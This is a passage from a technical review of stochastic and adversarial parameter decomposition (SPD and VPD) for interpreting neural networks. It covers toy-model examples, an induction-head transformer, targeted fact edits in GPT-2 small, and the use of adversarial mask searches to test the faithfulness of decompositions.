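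and likewise for $x_2$. The lookup table fails here too, since the union of two of its explanations multiplies by 4 and is wrong on both inputs.

### Splitting a copying matrix into a pentagon

The circle of copying pieces described earlier shows how large the errors become. Take five directions of length 1, $w_1$ to $w_5$, spaced 72 degrees apart like the points of a pentagon. The piece $w_kw_k^\top$ copies only what lies along $w_k$. The five pieces add up to 2.5 times the copying matrix $I$, so

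$$I=\sum_{k=1}^{5}w_kw_k^\top-1.5\,I$$

The last term, the correcting piece, has rank two, so SPD would need two subcomponents for it, but the results below are the same if one of those lies along $w_1$.

Now let the input be $w_1$ and mark only the piece $w_1w_1^\top$ as important. That piece gives the right answer by itself. If the other four pieces are all fully on, they add 1.5 times $w_1$, which the correcting piece cancels if it is fully on too.

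| The other four pieces | The correcting piece | Output, as a multiple of $w_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 1 |
| On | On | 1 |
| On | Off | 2.5 |
| Off | On | −0.5 |
| Random masks | Random mask | 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.51 |

A test that only deleted all the unimportant pieces together would not detect a problem. Random masks also give the right output on average, but on a typical draw the output is off by about half its correct size and its direction is wrong too. The average squared error is 0.31. Marking one piece as important instead of two lowers the minimality loss by 1, which reduces the total loss by only 0.003 at the coefficient SPD used for its five-feature model. The error is about a hundred times larger than this reduction, so the ordinary two-piece split has the lower total loss.

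Finer splits are worse. With 100 directions, the standard deviation of the output under random masks rises to about 14 times the correct output, and the worst masks give 50 or −48 times the correct output. In a transcoder, by contrast, finer pieces improve the score.

However, training could partly avoid this by dividing the correcting piece into many tiny ones, whose independent random masks would average out. In the pentagon, that would reduce the typical error from 0.56 to about 0.35. The worst masks would do exactly as much damage as before, so a search for harmful masks, which VPD added, guards against this kind of splitting more reliably than random draws do.

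### The same choice in a trained network

Bushnaq and colleagues tested almost this situation in 2025. In the toy model that stores five features in two dimensions, they inserted a two-by-two identity matrix between the matrix that compresses the features and the one that expands them. When one feature is on, the identity matrix receives a vector along one of the five pentagon directions.

SPD had 20 subcomponents available for the identity matrix, more than enough for the pentagon split. It used two, which add up to the identity, and the other 18 had negligible size. In a larger version, with 40 features in ten dimensions, it used ten subcomponents. APD failed to find the right mechanisms in this model.

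The result is more impressive than it looks from the small numbers, because minimality alone favors the wrong answer. Splitting the identity matrix into five pieces would need an average of about 0.25 importances per input, while two pieces need about 0.45. The averages are the same for the compressing matrix, where SPD did choose five. Each piece of the compressing matrix reads one input feature, so if that feature is off, the piece multiplies zero and its mask doesn't matter. Five pieces of the identity matrix would read overlapping directions, so each would respond to other features and disturb the output when it was on.

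### A split that came from the settings

One figure in the SPD paper seems to contradict this. In the network that computes functions of 100 features with 50 neurons, the output matrix should be a single block made of 50 subcomponents. When the coefficient on the minimality loss was too high, the matrix split into roughly one subcomponent per feature, and many of these also had small importances for other features.

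The incentive to split is much stronger here than in the pentagon. If the block is intact, every input with at least one active feature needs all 50 subcomponents, an average of about 32 importances per input. Splitting the block into one piece per feature would reduce that average to about one. With a high coefficient, that reduction outweighs a lot of error.

The researchers changed the coefficient, not the number of subcomponents available, so this isn't feature splitting in the usual sense. The run also had low importances and poor reconstruction, the usual signs of too high a coefficient, so a researcher who didn't know the right answer would still have had reason to reject it.

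Most of the splitting came from the negative masks that SPD's leaky hard sigmoid allowed. Bushnaq and colleagues report that it "largely disappears" once masks can't go below zero. They don't explain how negative masks caused it, and "largely" implies that some splitting may remain when the coefficient is badly chosen.

### Giving a language model's decomposition more room

The test on VPD's language model is more important, because results on a two-dimensional matrix are unlikely to be surprising. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed the model four times, with 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 times as many subcomponents as in their main run (about 19,000 to 156,000). They counted a subcomponent as alive if it was active at least once per million tokens.

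The number of live subcomponents stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000 in every run. That was roughly a third of the subcomponents in the smallest run and about 4% in the largest. Sparsity and reconstruction quality also stayed about the same, so the count didn't stay down because accuracy fell in the larger runs. For comparison, the researchers trained ordinary and cross-layer transcoders with about 4,000 and 32,000 latents. In a cross-layer transcoder, each latent writes to several layers. Nearly all the latents were alive at both sizes. The researchers say they have seen the pattern from the VPD runs in every model they have decomposed with SPD or VPD.

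The count depends on the definition, and the earlier figure of 9,972 alive subcomponents for the main run uses a different one, an average importance above 0.000001. Any subcomponent above that threshold must have some importance at least once per million tokens on average, so the lower count in the sweep presumably ignores very small importances. Bushnaq and colleagues warn that subcomponents often have tiny, meaningless importances that make a cutoff hard to choose. The choice of cutoff affects the count more than the trend, as long as all four runs used the same one.

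The pieces themselves could change even if the total stayed constant, so the researchers compared the directions that pieces write to in small and large decompositions. They counted two pieces as a match if the cosine similarity between their directions was above 0.5. A piece with two or more matches in the larger decomposition may have been split. In the small ordinary transcoder, 57.0% of latents had two or more matches, compared with only 2.7% of subcomponents in the smallest VPD run.

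That gap is not decisive, because VPD's pieces seldom match closely across runs. When the researchers repeated the main VPD run with different random seeds, the average similarity between a subcomponent's write direction and its closest counterpart was 0.48, just below the cutoff. For ordinary transcoders trained in the usual way, like those in the matching test, it was 0.81. Many VPD subcomponents would therefore have no match in another run, let alone two, whether or not splitting had occurred. A fairer comparison would consider only pieces that have at least one match.

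The differences between seeds also limit what we can conclude from the flat count. VPD uses a similar number of pieces in each run, but not clearly the same ones. Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much this matters, because a network may have a range of equally good decompositions rather than a single correct one.

The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports the flat count but attributes to the researchers the claim that the any-combination requirement explains it. That caution is reasonable because VPD differs from a transcoder in several ways, including that its pieces must sum to the original weights, and the sweep varied only capacity. Repeating the sweep with the importances as masks would show whether the count starts to grow once unimportant pieces always stay off. The comparison also left out Matryoshka sparse autoencoders, a newer design that trains dictionaries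 of several sizes inside one another. Goodfire lists them among the activation methods that have shown promise against splitting.

### When two mechanisms fit into one piece

SPD's rank-one pieces are supposed to be too simple to contain more than one mechanism, but two rank-one matrices can add up to another rank-one matrix. This happens whenever they read along the same line or write along the same line. Suppose a network stores two features in opposite directions of a single dimension:

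$$\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

By the standard that gave five pieces for five features, this matrix should split into the two on the right. But SPD can reproduce the output perfectly with the single piece on the left, marking it as important whenever either feature is on. If each feature is on 5% of the time, the importances sum to an average of 0.1 per input with two pieces and 0.0975 with the merged one, which counts only once when both features are on. The minimality loss therefore slightly favors the merged piece. This fault couldn't have appeared in the five-feature model because no two points of a pentagon lie in opposite directions.

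Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this merging in the decompositions they made while developing VPD. Some subcomponents seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, one when the inner activation was strongly positive and another when strongly negative. The merged piece in the example behaves this way, with an inner activation of 1 for the first feature and −1 for the second.

Calling this a mistake may seem fussy if the pieces share a direction anyway. Alex Gibson's 2025 post *Ping pong computation in superposition* describes a clearer case, a network designed by hand to hold many small circuits, only one of which runs at a time. The network divides each layer into blocks of neurons. The input goes into one block, and large negative biases switch off every block but one in the next layer. The data then passes back and forth between the two chosen blocks. Each pair of blocks can have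 different connections, so each pair can be a separate circuit.

Bushnaq and colleagues consider a version with 64 rank-one circuits in layers only 21 neurons wide. The problem appears in an example with eight starting blocks and eight target blocks of one neuron each, which makes 64 pairs. The circuits from starting neuron 3 to target neurons 5 and 6 are each a single weight. All eight circuits that start at neuron 3 take the same input, so together they form one column of the weight matrix, and a single column has rank one.

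SPD can therefore describe the whole matrix with eight pieces. When the circuit from 3 to 5 is running, the column also sends numbers to the other seven target neurons, but the biases have switched those off. The output is right and each input needs one piece, as it would with 64 separate pieces. But eight unrelated kinds of input activate the same piece. Here the circuits do different things, because each reaches a different neuron.

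### A penalty on frequent use

VPD addresses this with the frequency minimality loss described earlier, which grows as $s\log_2(1+s)$ with the number of positions $s$ where a subcomponent is important. Suppose each of the 64 circuits runs at 100 positions. They could be represented by eight pieces that are each important at 800 positions, or by 64 pieces that are each important at 100. The ordinary minimality loss counts 6,400 importances in both cases. The frequency loss is about 61,700 units for the eight pieces and about 42,600 for the 64, so separating the circuits now lowers the total loss.

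The logarithm has a justification in terms of how precisely one must store each piece. Storing a subcomponent with $b$ bits per number leaves an error proportional to $2^{-b}$. Suppose that this error harms the output only where the subcomponent is important, and that the harm at each position grows as the $n$-th power of the error. The total harm is then proportional to $s\,2^{-nb}$, and keeping it below a fixed limit requires

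$$b\ge\frac{1}{n}\log_2 s+\text{constant}$$

If $n$ is 2, a subcomponent that is important at four times as many positions needs one more bit per number. The total number of bits needed to describe it at those positions then grows roughly as $s\log_2 s$. Bushnaq and colleagues say they arrived at the formula largely by trial and error. They aren't confident it is the best choice, and they don't have a general measure of how simple a subcomponent's computation is.

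A drawback of the penalty, which follows from the same algebra, is that it doesn't distinguish two unrelated jobs from two cases of one general job. Suppose a subcomponent detects punctuation by reading one direction for commas and another for question marks, and writes the same signal for both. It is the sum of a comma piece and a question-mark piece. If the two directions don't overlap, either piece can be on or off when the other is needed, so the split passes the ablation tests. The split also lowers the frequency loss, so the penalty encourages a textbook case of feature splitting.

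This kind of splitting has a limit, because a matrix that takes in 768 numbers can be split into at most 768 pieces that each respond to one direction and not to the others, unless a later nonlinear function hides the overlap. We would therefore expect the count of alive subcomponents to be flat whether VPD avoids such splits or has already made all the available ones.

The language model results give some evidence that the penalty doesn't split everything it could. One query subcomponent and one key subcomponent in the second layer, which together direct attention to recent tokens, are important at 96.7% and 99.8% of positions. They are among the subcomponents whose splitting could lower the penalty most, but VPD kept them whole. However, six subcomponents of one matrix all respond to the first character of an emoticon. They could be parts of one higher-rank mechanism, or one mechanism divided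 by type of emoticon. Checking whether they are important on the same emoticons would help to distinguish these possibilities.

The method may also still merge separate mechanisms. The automatic label for one value subcomponent describes it as responding positively to function words, such as "the", and negatively to content words. This could be one mechanism that usefully contrasts the two kinds of word, or two mechanisms merged into one subcomponent. Bushnaq and colleagues warn that setting the coefficient on the frequency loss too low tends to produce fewer subcomponents, each with too many unrelated meanings.

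## Results on an induction-head model and GPT-2 small

None of the toy models in the SPD paper is a transformer. Christensen and Smith published the first extension of SPD to transformers in November 2025. They decomposed a tiny transformer with a known circuit, then used SPD to look for two facts about athletes in GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The first experiment gave a clear answer, though to an easy problem, while the second is much harder to interpret because the decomposition used only two sentences of text.

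### Queries, keys, values and induction

An attention head multiplies the activation vector at each position by three matrices, which give a query, a key and a value. The score of an earlier position is the dot product of its key with the current position's query. Softmax turns the scores into weights, and the head outputs the weighted average of the values.

*Making sense of parameter space decomposition* describes how rank-one pieces could do this. A query subcomponent reads one trigger at the current position, a key subcomponent reads another trigger at an earlier position, and both write in the same direction. If they write values of 3 and 4, their product adds 12 to the score before the usual rescaling. They would add nothing if their directions were perpendicular.

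An induction head continues a pattern from earlier in the text, which usually takes two layers. In a text that contains "Mary Smith" and later "Mary" again, a head in the first layer records at "Smith" that the previous word was "Mary". In the second layer, the query from the second "Mary" matches the key at "Smith", and the induction head copies "Smith" forward.

### A transformer that only does induction

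Christensen and Smith trained a model on sequences of 64 tokens with a vocabulary of 128. A special marker token appeared twice in each sequence, once at a random place and once at the end. The model had to predict the token that followed the first marker. In the sequence "C F ★ B D A ★", the answer is B. The model had two layers with one attention head each, no MLPs, and activation vectors of 16 numbers.

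SPD started with 100 subcomponents for each of the six query, key and value matrices, and used the attention-based predictor described earlier. It ended up using 16 of the 600:

| Matrix | Subcomponents used | Where they are important |
|---|---|---|
| First-layer query | 1 | The answer |
| First-layer key | 1 | The first marker, and about 18% of random positions |
| First-layer value | 1 | The first marker |
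| Second-layer query | 1 | The final marker |
| Second-layer key | 1 | The answer |
| Second-layer value | 11 | The answer, about five at a time |

The paper doesn't give the importance threshold behind these counts.

These pieces form the expected circuit. In the first layer, the key subcomponent turns a token at position $n$ into a key that matches queries from position $n+1$. The answer therefore attends to the marker just before it, and the value subcomponent passes on the fact that the previous token was a marker. In the second layer, the final marker's query matches the answer's key. The 11 value subcomponents then carry the answer's identity to the end of the sequence, where the model makes its prediction.

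To check the first step, Christensen and Smith left out the position information when they calculated the answer's query. The attention from the answer to the first marker fell from 1.0 to 0.094, although the marker's key still contained its own position. Attention spread evenly over the available positions would give the marker about 0.06 on average, so most of the effect had gone. This is good evidence that the first step depends on position. It supports their interpretation of the circuit more than it supports the decomposition, because the test doesn't require SPD.

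The second-layer value matrix needs more pieces because it has to distinguish 128 possible answers. A single rank-one piece could only place them at different points along one line, where they would be hard to tell apart.

The other matrices compute something simpler than they would in a language model. The same marker always signals the pattern, so one direction is enough to recognize it. A general induction head has to match any repeated token with its earlier occurrence, which probably requires many query and key subcomponents. The experiment doesn't show whether SPD could find them.

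### How closely does the decomposition match the model?

The subcomponents add up to the original weights almost exactly, with a mean squared error of 0.000000003. When Christensen and Smith set every mask to its causal importance, the predictions differed from the original model's by a KL divergence of only 0.0001.

That test removes all the unimportant pieces together, so it is the weaker kind of check, which can miss errors that cancel out. Training also used random masks, but the paper's results table doesn't include the error under them. Bushnaq and colleagues later noted that nobody applying SPD had measured how much the output changes under ablations chosen to damage it.

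The attention patterns also matched less well than the outputs. The divergence between the original and decomposed patterns was 0.002 in the second layer but 0.385 in the first. Much of the first-layer divergence may be harmless. The query subcomponent there is important only at the answer, so at the other 62 or 63 positions the decomposed model has almost no query and its attention is nearly uniform. The final prediction doesn't depend on what those positions attend to.

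However, the second-layer query is also switched off nearly everywhere, so the explanation holds only if the original second-layer attention was already close to uniform at those positions. Christensen and Smith don't discuss this gap in the explanation. Measuring the divergence only at the answer would show whether it matters.

They also compared SPD with a simpler way to shrink the model. This method splits every matrix by singular value decomposition, then repeatedly deletes the smallest remaining piece from whichever matrix the deletion changes the output least, until the change exceeds a set tolerance. SPD matched the model's output with fewer pieces. The simpler method is a weak baseline, because it splits each matrix without accounting for the rest of the network and the pruned model has to use the same pieces for every input.

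### Two sentences in GPT-2 small

Christensen and Smith wanted to know whether SPD could be used to answer a narrow question about a model without decomposing everything the model does. They trained a decomposition of GPT-2 small on only two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". The model already predicted the last word of each correctly. They gave each matrix 768 subcomponents and trained for 20,000 steps.

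The model needed 96 active subcomponents in total for the two sentences, which the researchers call a 99% reduction in size. That figure is correct, since even if all 96 came from the model's largest layer matrices, they would hold about 370,000 numbers, compared with 85 million weights in the 12 layers. But the count is weak evidence of how compact GPT-2's mechanisms are, because most of the model isn't needed for two short sentences.

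Attention makes the count look even smaller. A head with no important query or key subcomponents still attends to every position equally. The word before "golf" is the sixth token, so uniform attention there gives "Woods" a weight of one sixth. That could be enough to carry information about the athlete to the end of the sentence without any active query or key subcomponents. In a text of 500 tokens, the weight would be 0.002.

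### When unused pieces become room for new computation

Training on so little text also means SPD could find circuits that GPT-2 doesn't have. It could reproduce the two answers with a few new pieces in the last layer that write "golf" or "basketball" directly, mark nearly everything in the earlier layers as unimportant, and use filler pieces to match the original weights. Random masks should penalize this false decomposition, but Christensen and Smith report often seeing signs of it, with many active pieces in the last layer and very few elsewhere.

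Their remedy, mentioned earlier, was to mask only a random subset $M$ of the layers in each run:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{partial}}=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(f\big(x\mid \{W'^{\,l}\}_{l\in M},\,\{W^l\}_{l\notin M}\big),\;f(x\mid W)\Big)$$

One version of this loss sets the masks equal to the importances, and another draws them at random.

To see why it helps, suppose GPT-2's early layers produce a "golf" signal of strength 1 and the last layer adds nothing to it. The false decomposition removes the signal from the early layers and has the last layer produce it instead.

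| Early layers | Last layer | Strength of the "golf" signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 1 |
| Masked | Masked | 1 |
| Original | Masked | 2 |
| Masked | Original | 0 |

The ordinary loss tests only the second row, where the false circuit works perfectly. The partial loss also tests the last two rows, where the circuit fails. Christensen and Smith gave each partial loss a coefficient of 10 and each ordinary reconstruction loss a coefficient of 0.1, so training relied mainly on the partial losses.

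### Suppressing a fact about Tiger Woods

In the first MLP layer, SPD found two subcomponents that were important only for the Kobe Bryant sentence, one at "obe" (the tokenizer splits "Kobe") and one at "Bryant". It found one that was important only at "Woods". Christensen and Smith then edited the original GPT-2, not the decomposed copy, by removing whatever its weights did between the directions that each subcomponent reads and writes:

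$$W\leftarrow W-(\hat u^\top W\hat v)\,\hat u\hat v^\top$$

Here $\hat v$ and $\hat u$ are the read and write directions, scaled to length 1. For example, take

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\0&2\end{pmatrix}$$

and a subcomponent that reads the first input and writes to the first output. The edit changes the 3 to 0 and leaves the rest alone. If the subcomponent itself accounted for only 2 of that 3, subtracting it would have left 1.

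Editing the original weights is a good choice because suppressing those directions in GPT-2 should have little effect if SPD's decomposition contains a connection that GPT-2 doesn't use. The edits greatly reduced the probability of the right sport. For Kobe Bryant, the largest effect came from suppressing a direction at both names, while suppressing one at a single name was enough for Tiger Woods. The researchers suggest that "Kobe" alone already points to basketball, whereas "Tiger" usually isn't a name.

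The edits had little effect on the model's predictions about the other athlete or about 100 facts written by GPT-5, such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in Paris France". This shows that the edits don't damage the model in general, but it is weaker evidence that they remove a specific fact, because the published examples contain neither athlete's name. An edit that stopped the model from recognizing "Woods" would pass the same test.

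Christensen and Smith also note that the edited model still answers "Tiger Woods" when asked for the most famous athlete in golf. They take this as a sign that they suppressed only the link from athlete to sport, which fits earlier findings that language models store facts in one direction. But that question doesn't contain "Woods" either, so the edited directions would have little to respond to. A better test would be to ask the edited model for other facts about Tiger Woods, such as his nationality, and for the sports of other golfers.

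The same problem affects the claim that some facts originate in the first MLP layer. Causal tracing, an older method that corrupts the input and then restores one part of the network at a time, suggested that the two facts could be edited anywhere in roughly the first six layers. For the Kobe Bryant sentence, the researchers could delete the whole MLP layer where an edit was most effective and still get the right answer, so they conclude that the fact isn't stored there. The test is a useful warning against assuming that a fact is stored where editing it works best, but it doesn't prove their conclusion, because a later layer might compensate for the deletion. The warning also applies to their own result, since an edit to the first layer could work because later layers rely on its information about who the sentence is about, even if the link to golf is stored in a later layer.

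Christensen and Smith acknowledge several of these limits. They describe their evaluation as qualitative and task-specific, and say that the correct decomposition is hard to establish even for toy transformers. Their evidence that the decompositions are faithful comes mostly from ablations. They also leave open whether the method would work on larger models, and note that their predictor requires extra computation.

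### A later test of decomposing only a few prompts

The GPT-2 training set contains about 15 tokens, so each matrix receives at most about 15 different activation vectors, which can span only that many of 768 dimensions. In the remaining dimensions, SPD can give the subcomponents almost any values that add up to the original weights.

Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) show this in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, using the toy model with five features and an identity matrix. They ran the original SPD algorithm on data in which only the second feature was ever active. The subcomponents were correct for that feature but arbitrary for the other four, because the weights for those four were only ever multiplied by zero.

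The next experiment applied the same approach to a 12-layer language model about the size of GPT-2 small. Its data were two fragments of Python code, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which the model completes with "np" and "pd". The decomposition reproduced both completions, but removing any one of its subcomponents seriously disrupted the model on ordinary text.

This seems to conflict with the narrow effects Christensen and Smith found, but the tests were different. Vigouroux and Sharkey removed whole subcomponents, including their arbitrary parts, and measured nearly the worst damage (the 99th percentile) over more than 100,000 tokens. Christensen and Smith suppressed three selected connections in the original weights and checked 100 short facts. Vigouroux and Sharkey's test is much more demanding, and it suggests that most of the 96 GPT-2 subcomponents wouldn't be safe to interpret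 or remove outside the two sentences.

Vigouroux and Sharkey solve this by training on ordinary text at the same time. Each matrix gets a catch-all component, like VPD's delta component, which holds everything the chosen prompts don't need. Training keeps it fully on for ordinary text and ablates it as harmfully as possible on the chosen prompts. In the 12-layer model, this gave 248 subcomponents. Some mattered only for "np", some only for "pd", and some for both. Removing the subcomponents specific to one completion erased that completion with almost no effect on other text.

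They also swapped the write directions of two pairs of subcomponents, after adjusting their sizes. The model then completed "numpy" with "pd" and "pandas" with "np", while its predictions on most other text barely changed. Training never optimizes for swaps, so this is stronger evidence than another ablation. However, they tried only these two pairs, and short memorized phrases are easy to edit. The method also uses VPD's harmful ablations, so its success isn't evidence that SPD's random masks would have been enough.

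Even with this fix, the targeted method can merge mechanisms when the data is narrow. If two pieces of one matrix always act together at constant strength on the chosen prompts, one piece can replace both. For the same two code fragments in the four-layer model that VPD decomposed, the targeted method found 77 subcomponents, while 1,708 from the full decomposition were active. This merging probably also helped keep the GPT-2 count down to 96.

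Vigouroux and Sharkey also built a small transformer with a deliberate backup, the kind of test Mueller had recommended. The model has two attention layers and must copy a number. During training, they randomly switched off one layer or the other so that each learned to do the job alone. Their method missed many of the attention subcomponents and left them in the catch-all component. This follows from the definition of causal importance, which requires only one of two interchangeable parts. But it is a serious problem for anyone trying to erase a fact, since the missed copy would still work.

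### Other transformers

Little other published work applies SPD itself to trained transformers. Its public code includes settings for small models trained on SimpleStories, but no numerical results from those settings seem to have been published. Finke's *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* describes the dataset, which has two million simple synthetic stories in each of English and Japanese. The LessWrong discussion includes a preliminary result on a tiny language model, but reports it only informally.

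More is known about related methods on GPT-2 small. Cao and colleagues decomposed all 72 of the model's layer matrices with their own method, which learns components together with activation features. In one known induction head, they found a query component active on names and a key component active on tokens that follow names. Removing both suppressed the head's induction pattern. SPD found the same kind of match in the toy transformer, but GPT-2 small learned from ordinary text. The key component responds to a token after any name, whichever name it is, so the decomposition may still be too coarse to explain how the head picks the right token.

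Cao and colleagues also applied VPD to the input matrix of GPT-2's first MLP, in the layer where Christensen and Smith made their edits. They removed the components with the largest estimated effect on a chosen output feature, and compared the change in that feature with the change in all the others. Removing VPD's components was no better than chance, at 0.9 times the selectivity of removing random components, compared with 3.1 times for their own method. They used the same VPD loss coefficients for three very different models, so poor tuning may explain some of the gap. Still, the three successful edits in the SPD experiment may not be typical of what parameter decomposition finds in that layer.

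## Where random masks fall short on a full language model

By definition, a causally unimportant subcomponent can be present or absent in any combination with the others without changing the model's output. SPD's random masks test this only on average. That was enough for the toy models, but when Bushnaq and colleagues moved to language models, they found they had "under-appreciated" the worst case. VPD differs from SPD mainly in searching for the worst case directly.

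### How a good average can hide a bad worst case

Suppose twenty subcomponents each add 0.2 to a signal, and a later layer caps the signal at 1. With all twenty intact, the total is 4 and the capped signal is 1. If the predictor gives all twenty an importance of 0, random masks keep half of each on average, so the total is usually near 2 and the capped signal is still 1. The total falls below 1 about once in 33,000 draws, and then usually only slightly. The stochastic loss is therefore almost zero, and the minimality loss is lowest when all twenty have an importance of 0, even though removing them all takes the signal from 1 to 0.

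The gap between typical and worst cases also grows with the number of pieces. In the earlier example of unused circuits that interfere with an output, suppose there are $N$ circuits, half adding $c$ and half subtracting it. Random masks typically move the output by $c\sqrt{N/12}$, while the worst masks move it by $cN/2$, which is $\sqrt{3N}$ times as much. The language model that VPD decomposed has 9,972 alive subcomponents and needs about 205 at a typical position. With the other 9,767 as $N$, the worst case would be about 170 times the typical one, and its squared error about 29,000 times as large. A real network isn't this simple, but a low average error over random masks guarantees very little about the worst case.

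When Bushnaq and colleagues trained without an adversary, a search could find permitted masks that made the reconstruction worse than random. These masks changed only what the predictor had marked as wholly or partly removable, so the decomposition was badly wrong about what the model needed.

As a control, they also repeated the main decomposition without the adversarial loss, keeping every other setting the same. They compared the two decompositions' prediction losses at different values of $r$, which sets how much of a subcomponent's removable part stays. They write that the adversarial loss "greatly improves" performance when $r$ is small, but they don't quantify the improvement in their discussion.

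One would expect training with random masks to do badly at small values of $r$, because these values remove nearly everything removable at once. The chance that 100 independent random draws all fall below 0.1 is one in $10^{100}$, so this training never tests anything close to that case. Setting all the values of $r$ near zero on some training steps might fix this with less compute than an adversary needs. Comparing that version with VPD would show how much of VPD's improvement requires an adversary.

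### Searching for harmful masks

VPD's adversarial loss uses the most damaging masks that the search can find:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adversarial}}=\max_{r}\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}D\Big(f(x_b\mid W),\,f\big(x_b\mid W'(r)\big)\Big)$$

Here $B$ is the number of texts in a batch, and $D$ is the KL divergence between the original and masked predictions. The search adjusts the values of $r$, which the researchers call sources, by projected gradient ascent. It repeatedly moves them in the direction that increases the error and clips any value that leaves the range from 0 to 1.

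The cancelling pair from the discussion of causal importance shows how quickly this search can increase the error. Subcomponent A adds 3 to an output and B subtracts 3. If both wrongly have an importance of 0, the squared error is $9(r_A-r_B)^2$. Suppose the search starts at $r_A=0.6$ and $r_B=0.5$, where the error is 0.09. The slopes are 1.8 and −1.8, so with a step size of 0.1 the sources move to 0.78 and 0.32, and the error rises to 1.9. The next step would take them to about 1.61 and −0.51, but the cutoff changes these to 1 and 0, which gives the largest possible error, 9. Training then adjusts the subcomponents and the predictor to reduce the error under these masks, for example by raising both importances.

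A thorough search for every batch would take too much compute, so VPD keeps its sources from one batch to the next and updates them three times per training step. The optimizer, Adam, moves each source by roughly 0.01 per update, so three updates from a fresh start would barely change the masks. Because the sources persist, they can cross their whole range in a few dozen training steps. Each of the 64 text slots in a batch has its own source for every position and subcomponent, which comes to about 1.28 billion numbers. The delta components have adversarial sources too.

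Persistence is a heuristic, and Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that the sources could get stuck at harmless values during training, which would make the loss useless. They therefore also evaluate the decomposition with fresh sources and more updates. At the end of training, the divergence was 0.57 with the persistent sources and 0.93 with the fresh ones. This may be partly because training masks only a random subset of the matrices at a time.

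Gradient search can fail where gradients are zero, a weakness it shares with APD's attributions. In the example with twenty subcomponents, the capped signal is flat around a typical starting point, so the gradient gives no direction for the search. Real networks mostly saturate more smoothly, and Adam can make good progress even with very small gradients, but a failed search doesn't prove that no harmful masks exist.

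VPD also keeps the random masks, with the same weight as the adversarial ones. The random masks mainly stop training from stalling early on, and they also keep it from focusing on the worst case at the expense of ordinary performance.

### Telling a defect from noise

An unrestricted adversary could make the otherwise harmless interference from unused circuits add up to a large error, which would rule out decompositions that the researchers consider valid.

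VPD is meant to penalize masks that do damage on many texts, but not masks that do damage only by exploiting noise in a single text. The fresh evaluations therefore use the same sources for every text in a batch. In training, each source stays in its slot while the texts change, so it can't be tuned to any one text for long.

Suppose there are 100 such circuits, each contributing 0.01, with signs that vary at random from text to text. Masks chosen for a single text can push its output by about 0.5. If 128 texts have to share the same masks, the search can push their average output by at most about 0.035, because removing a circuit helps on some texts and hurts on others. If each circuit's sign were the same on every text, the average push would still be 0.5. That would be a systematic defect, which someone editing the model might well run into.

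### The 67-million-parameter model

Bushnaq and colleagues trained the target model, which has four layers with six attention heads each, on part of the Pile, a large collection of English text and code. Of its 38,912 subcomponents, 9,972 ended up alive, meaning that their average importance was above 0.000001. The model needs an average of 205 subcomponents at each token position, or about 8.5 per matrix, if we count every one with an importance above zero. The first layer has 3,709 alive subcomponents, the second has only 848, and the last has 3,472.

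How well these pieces reproduce the model depends on the masks used. The table gives the prediction loss without the delta components, and the fraction of its training that the target model took to reach the same loss.

| Masks | Loss | Equivalent share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| Every subcomponent kept whole | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
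| Only importances above 0 kept | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only importances above 0.1 kept | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Importances used as masks | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only importances above 0.5 kept | 3.02 | 8.0% |

When the loss rises from 2.71 to 3.02, the typical probability the model gives to the correct next token falls from about 6.7% to 4.9%. Language models improve quickly at first and then very slowly, so most of the training goes into the last few tenths of improvement, and this rise is about that large. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, made this argument against sparse autoencoders, whose losses look much better on an ordinary scale than when converted into the training compute needed to reach them.

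By this measure, VPD's reconstruction is far from complete. With only the important subcomponents present, the model performs as it did about an eighth of the way through training. Still, the only comparable figure Bushnaq and colleagues know of is the 10% for the GPT-4 dictionary from the opening section, and that dictionary covered a single layer, whereas VPD replaces all 24 matrices at once. The researchers caution that the comparison assumes both models used their training compute about equally efficiently. The models also differ enormously in size, so I would read little into which number is higher.

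Random masks do better than removing every unimportant subcomponent, probably because they leave half of each one in place on average. Many of these subcomponents must therefore contribute something useful, even if very little. Dropping subcomponents with importances between 0 and 0.1 only raises the loss from 2.94 to 2.95.

### Longer searches still break the decomposition

Bushnaq and colleagues tested the finished decomposition on 128 texts, with fresh sources shared across the texts:

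| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of about 8. The masked model is still better than that after 80 steps, but much worse after 160, which is possible because it can assign high probability to the wrong tokens. So a long enough search still finds masks that make the output worse than random, which is the problem that motivated VPD.

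The researchers conclude that the decomposition is "somewhat robust" to about 20 steps and "clearly not at all robust" to 160 or more. They don't expect or want complete robustness, for the reasons above, but they suspect that much more robustness is achievable.

The interference argument only partly explains away these results. The 128 texts shared their sources, so the search couldn't simply fit the noise in a single text. Either the decomposition has defects that affect many texts, or a long search can exploit noise across many texts at once. The difference matters for editing the model, and testing the harmful masks on new texts could help distinguish the two. Masks that exploit a systematic defect should still do damage there, while masks fitted to noise should do much less.

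Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that searches may work better if they concentrate on combinations of subcomponents that are important for other texts in the same batch. These combinations matter more in practice than arbitrary ones because people will want to combine explanations of different texts.

### Six subcomponents or 150?

The adversary also makes a big difference to explanations of single predictions. For the prompt "The princess lost", the target model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues wanted to find the subcomponents responsible for this one prediction. They froze the subcomponents and trained a new set of importances, with a penalty for each subcomponent kept and a loss for failing to predict "her". They did this with different kinds of masks, and then tested what was left under several kinds too:

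| Masks used for pruning | Subcomponents left | Probability of "her" with importances as masks | With random masks | With adversarial masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random and adversarial | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |
| Importances only | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
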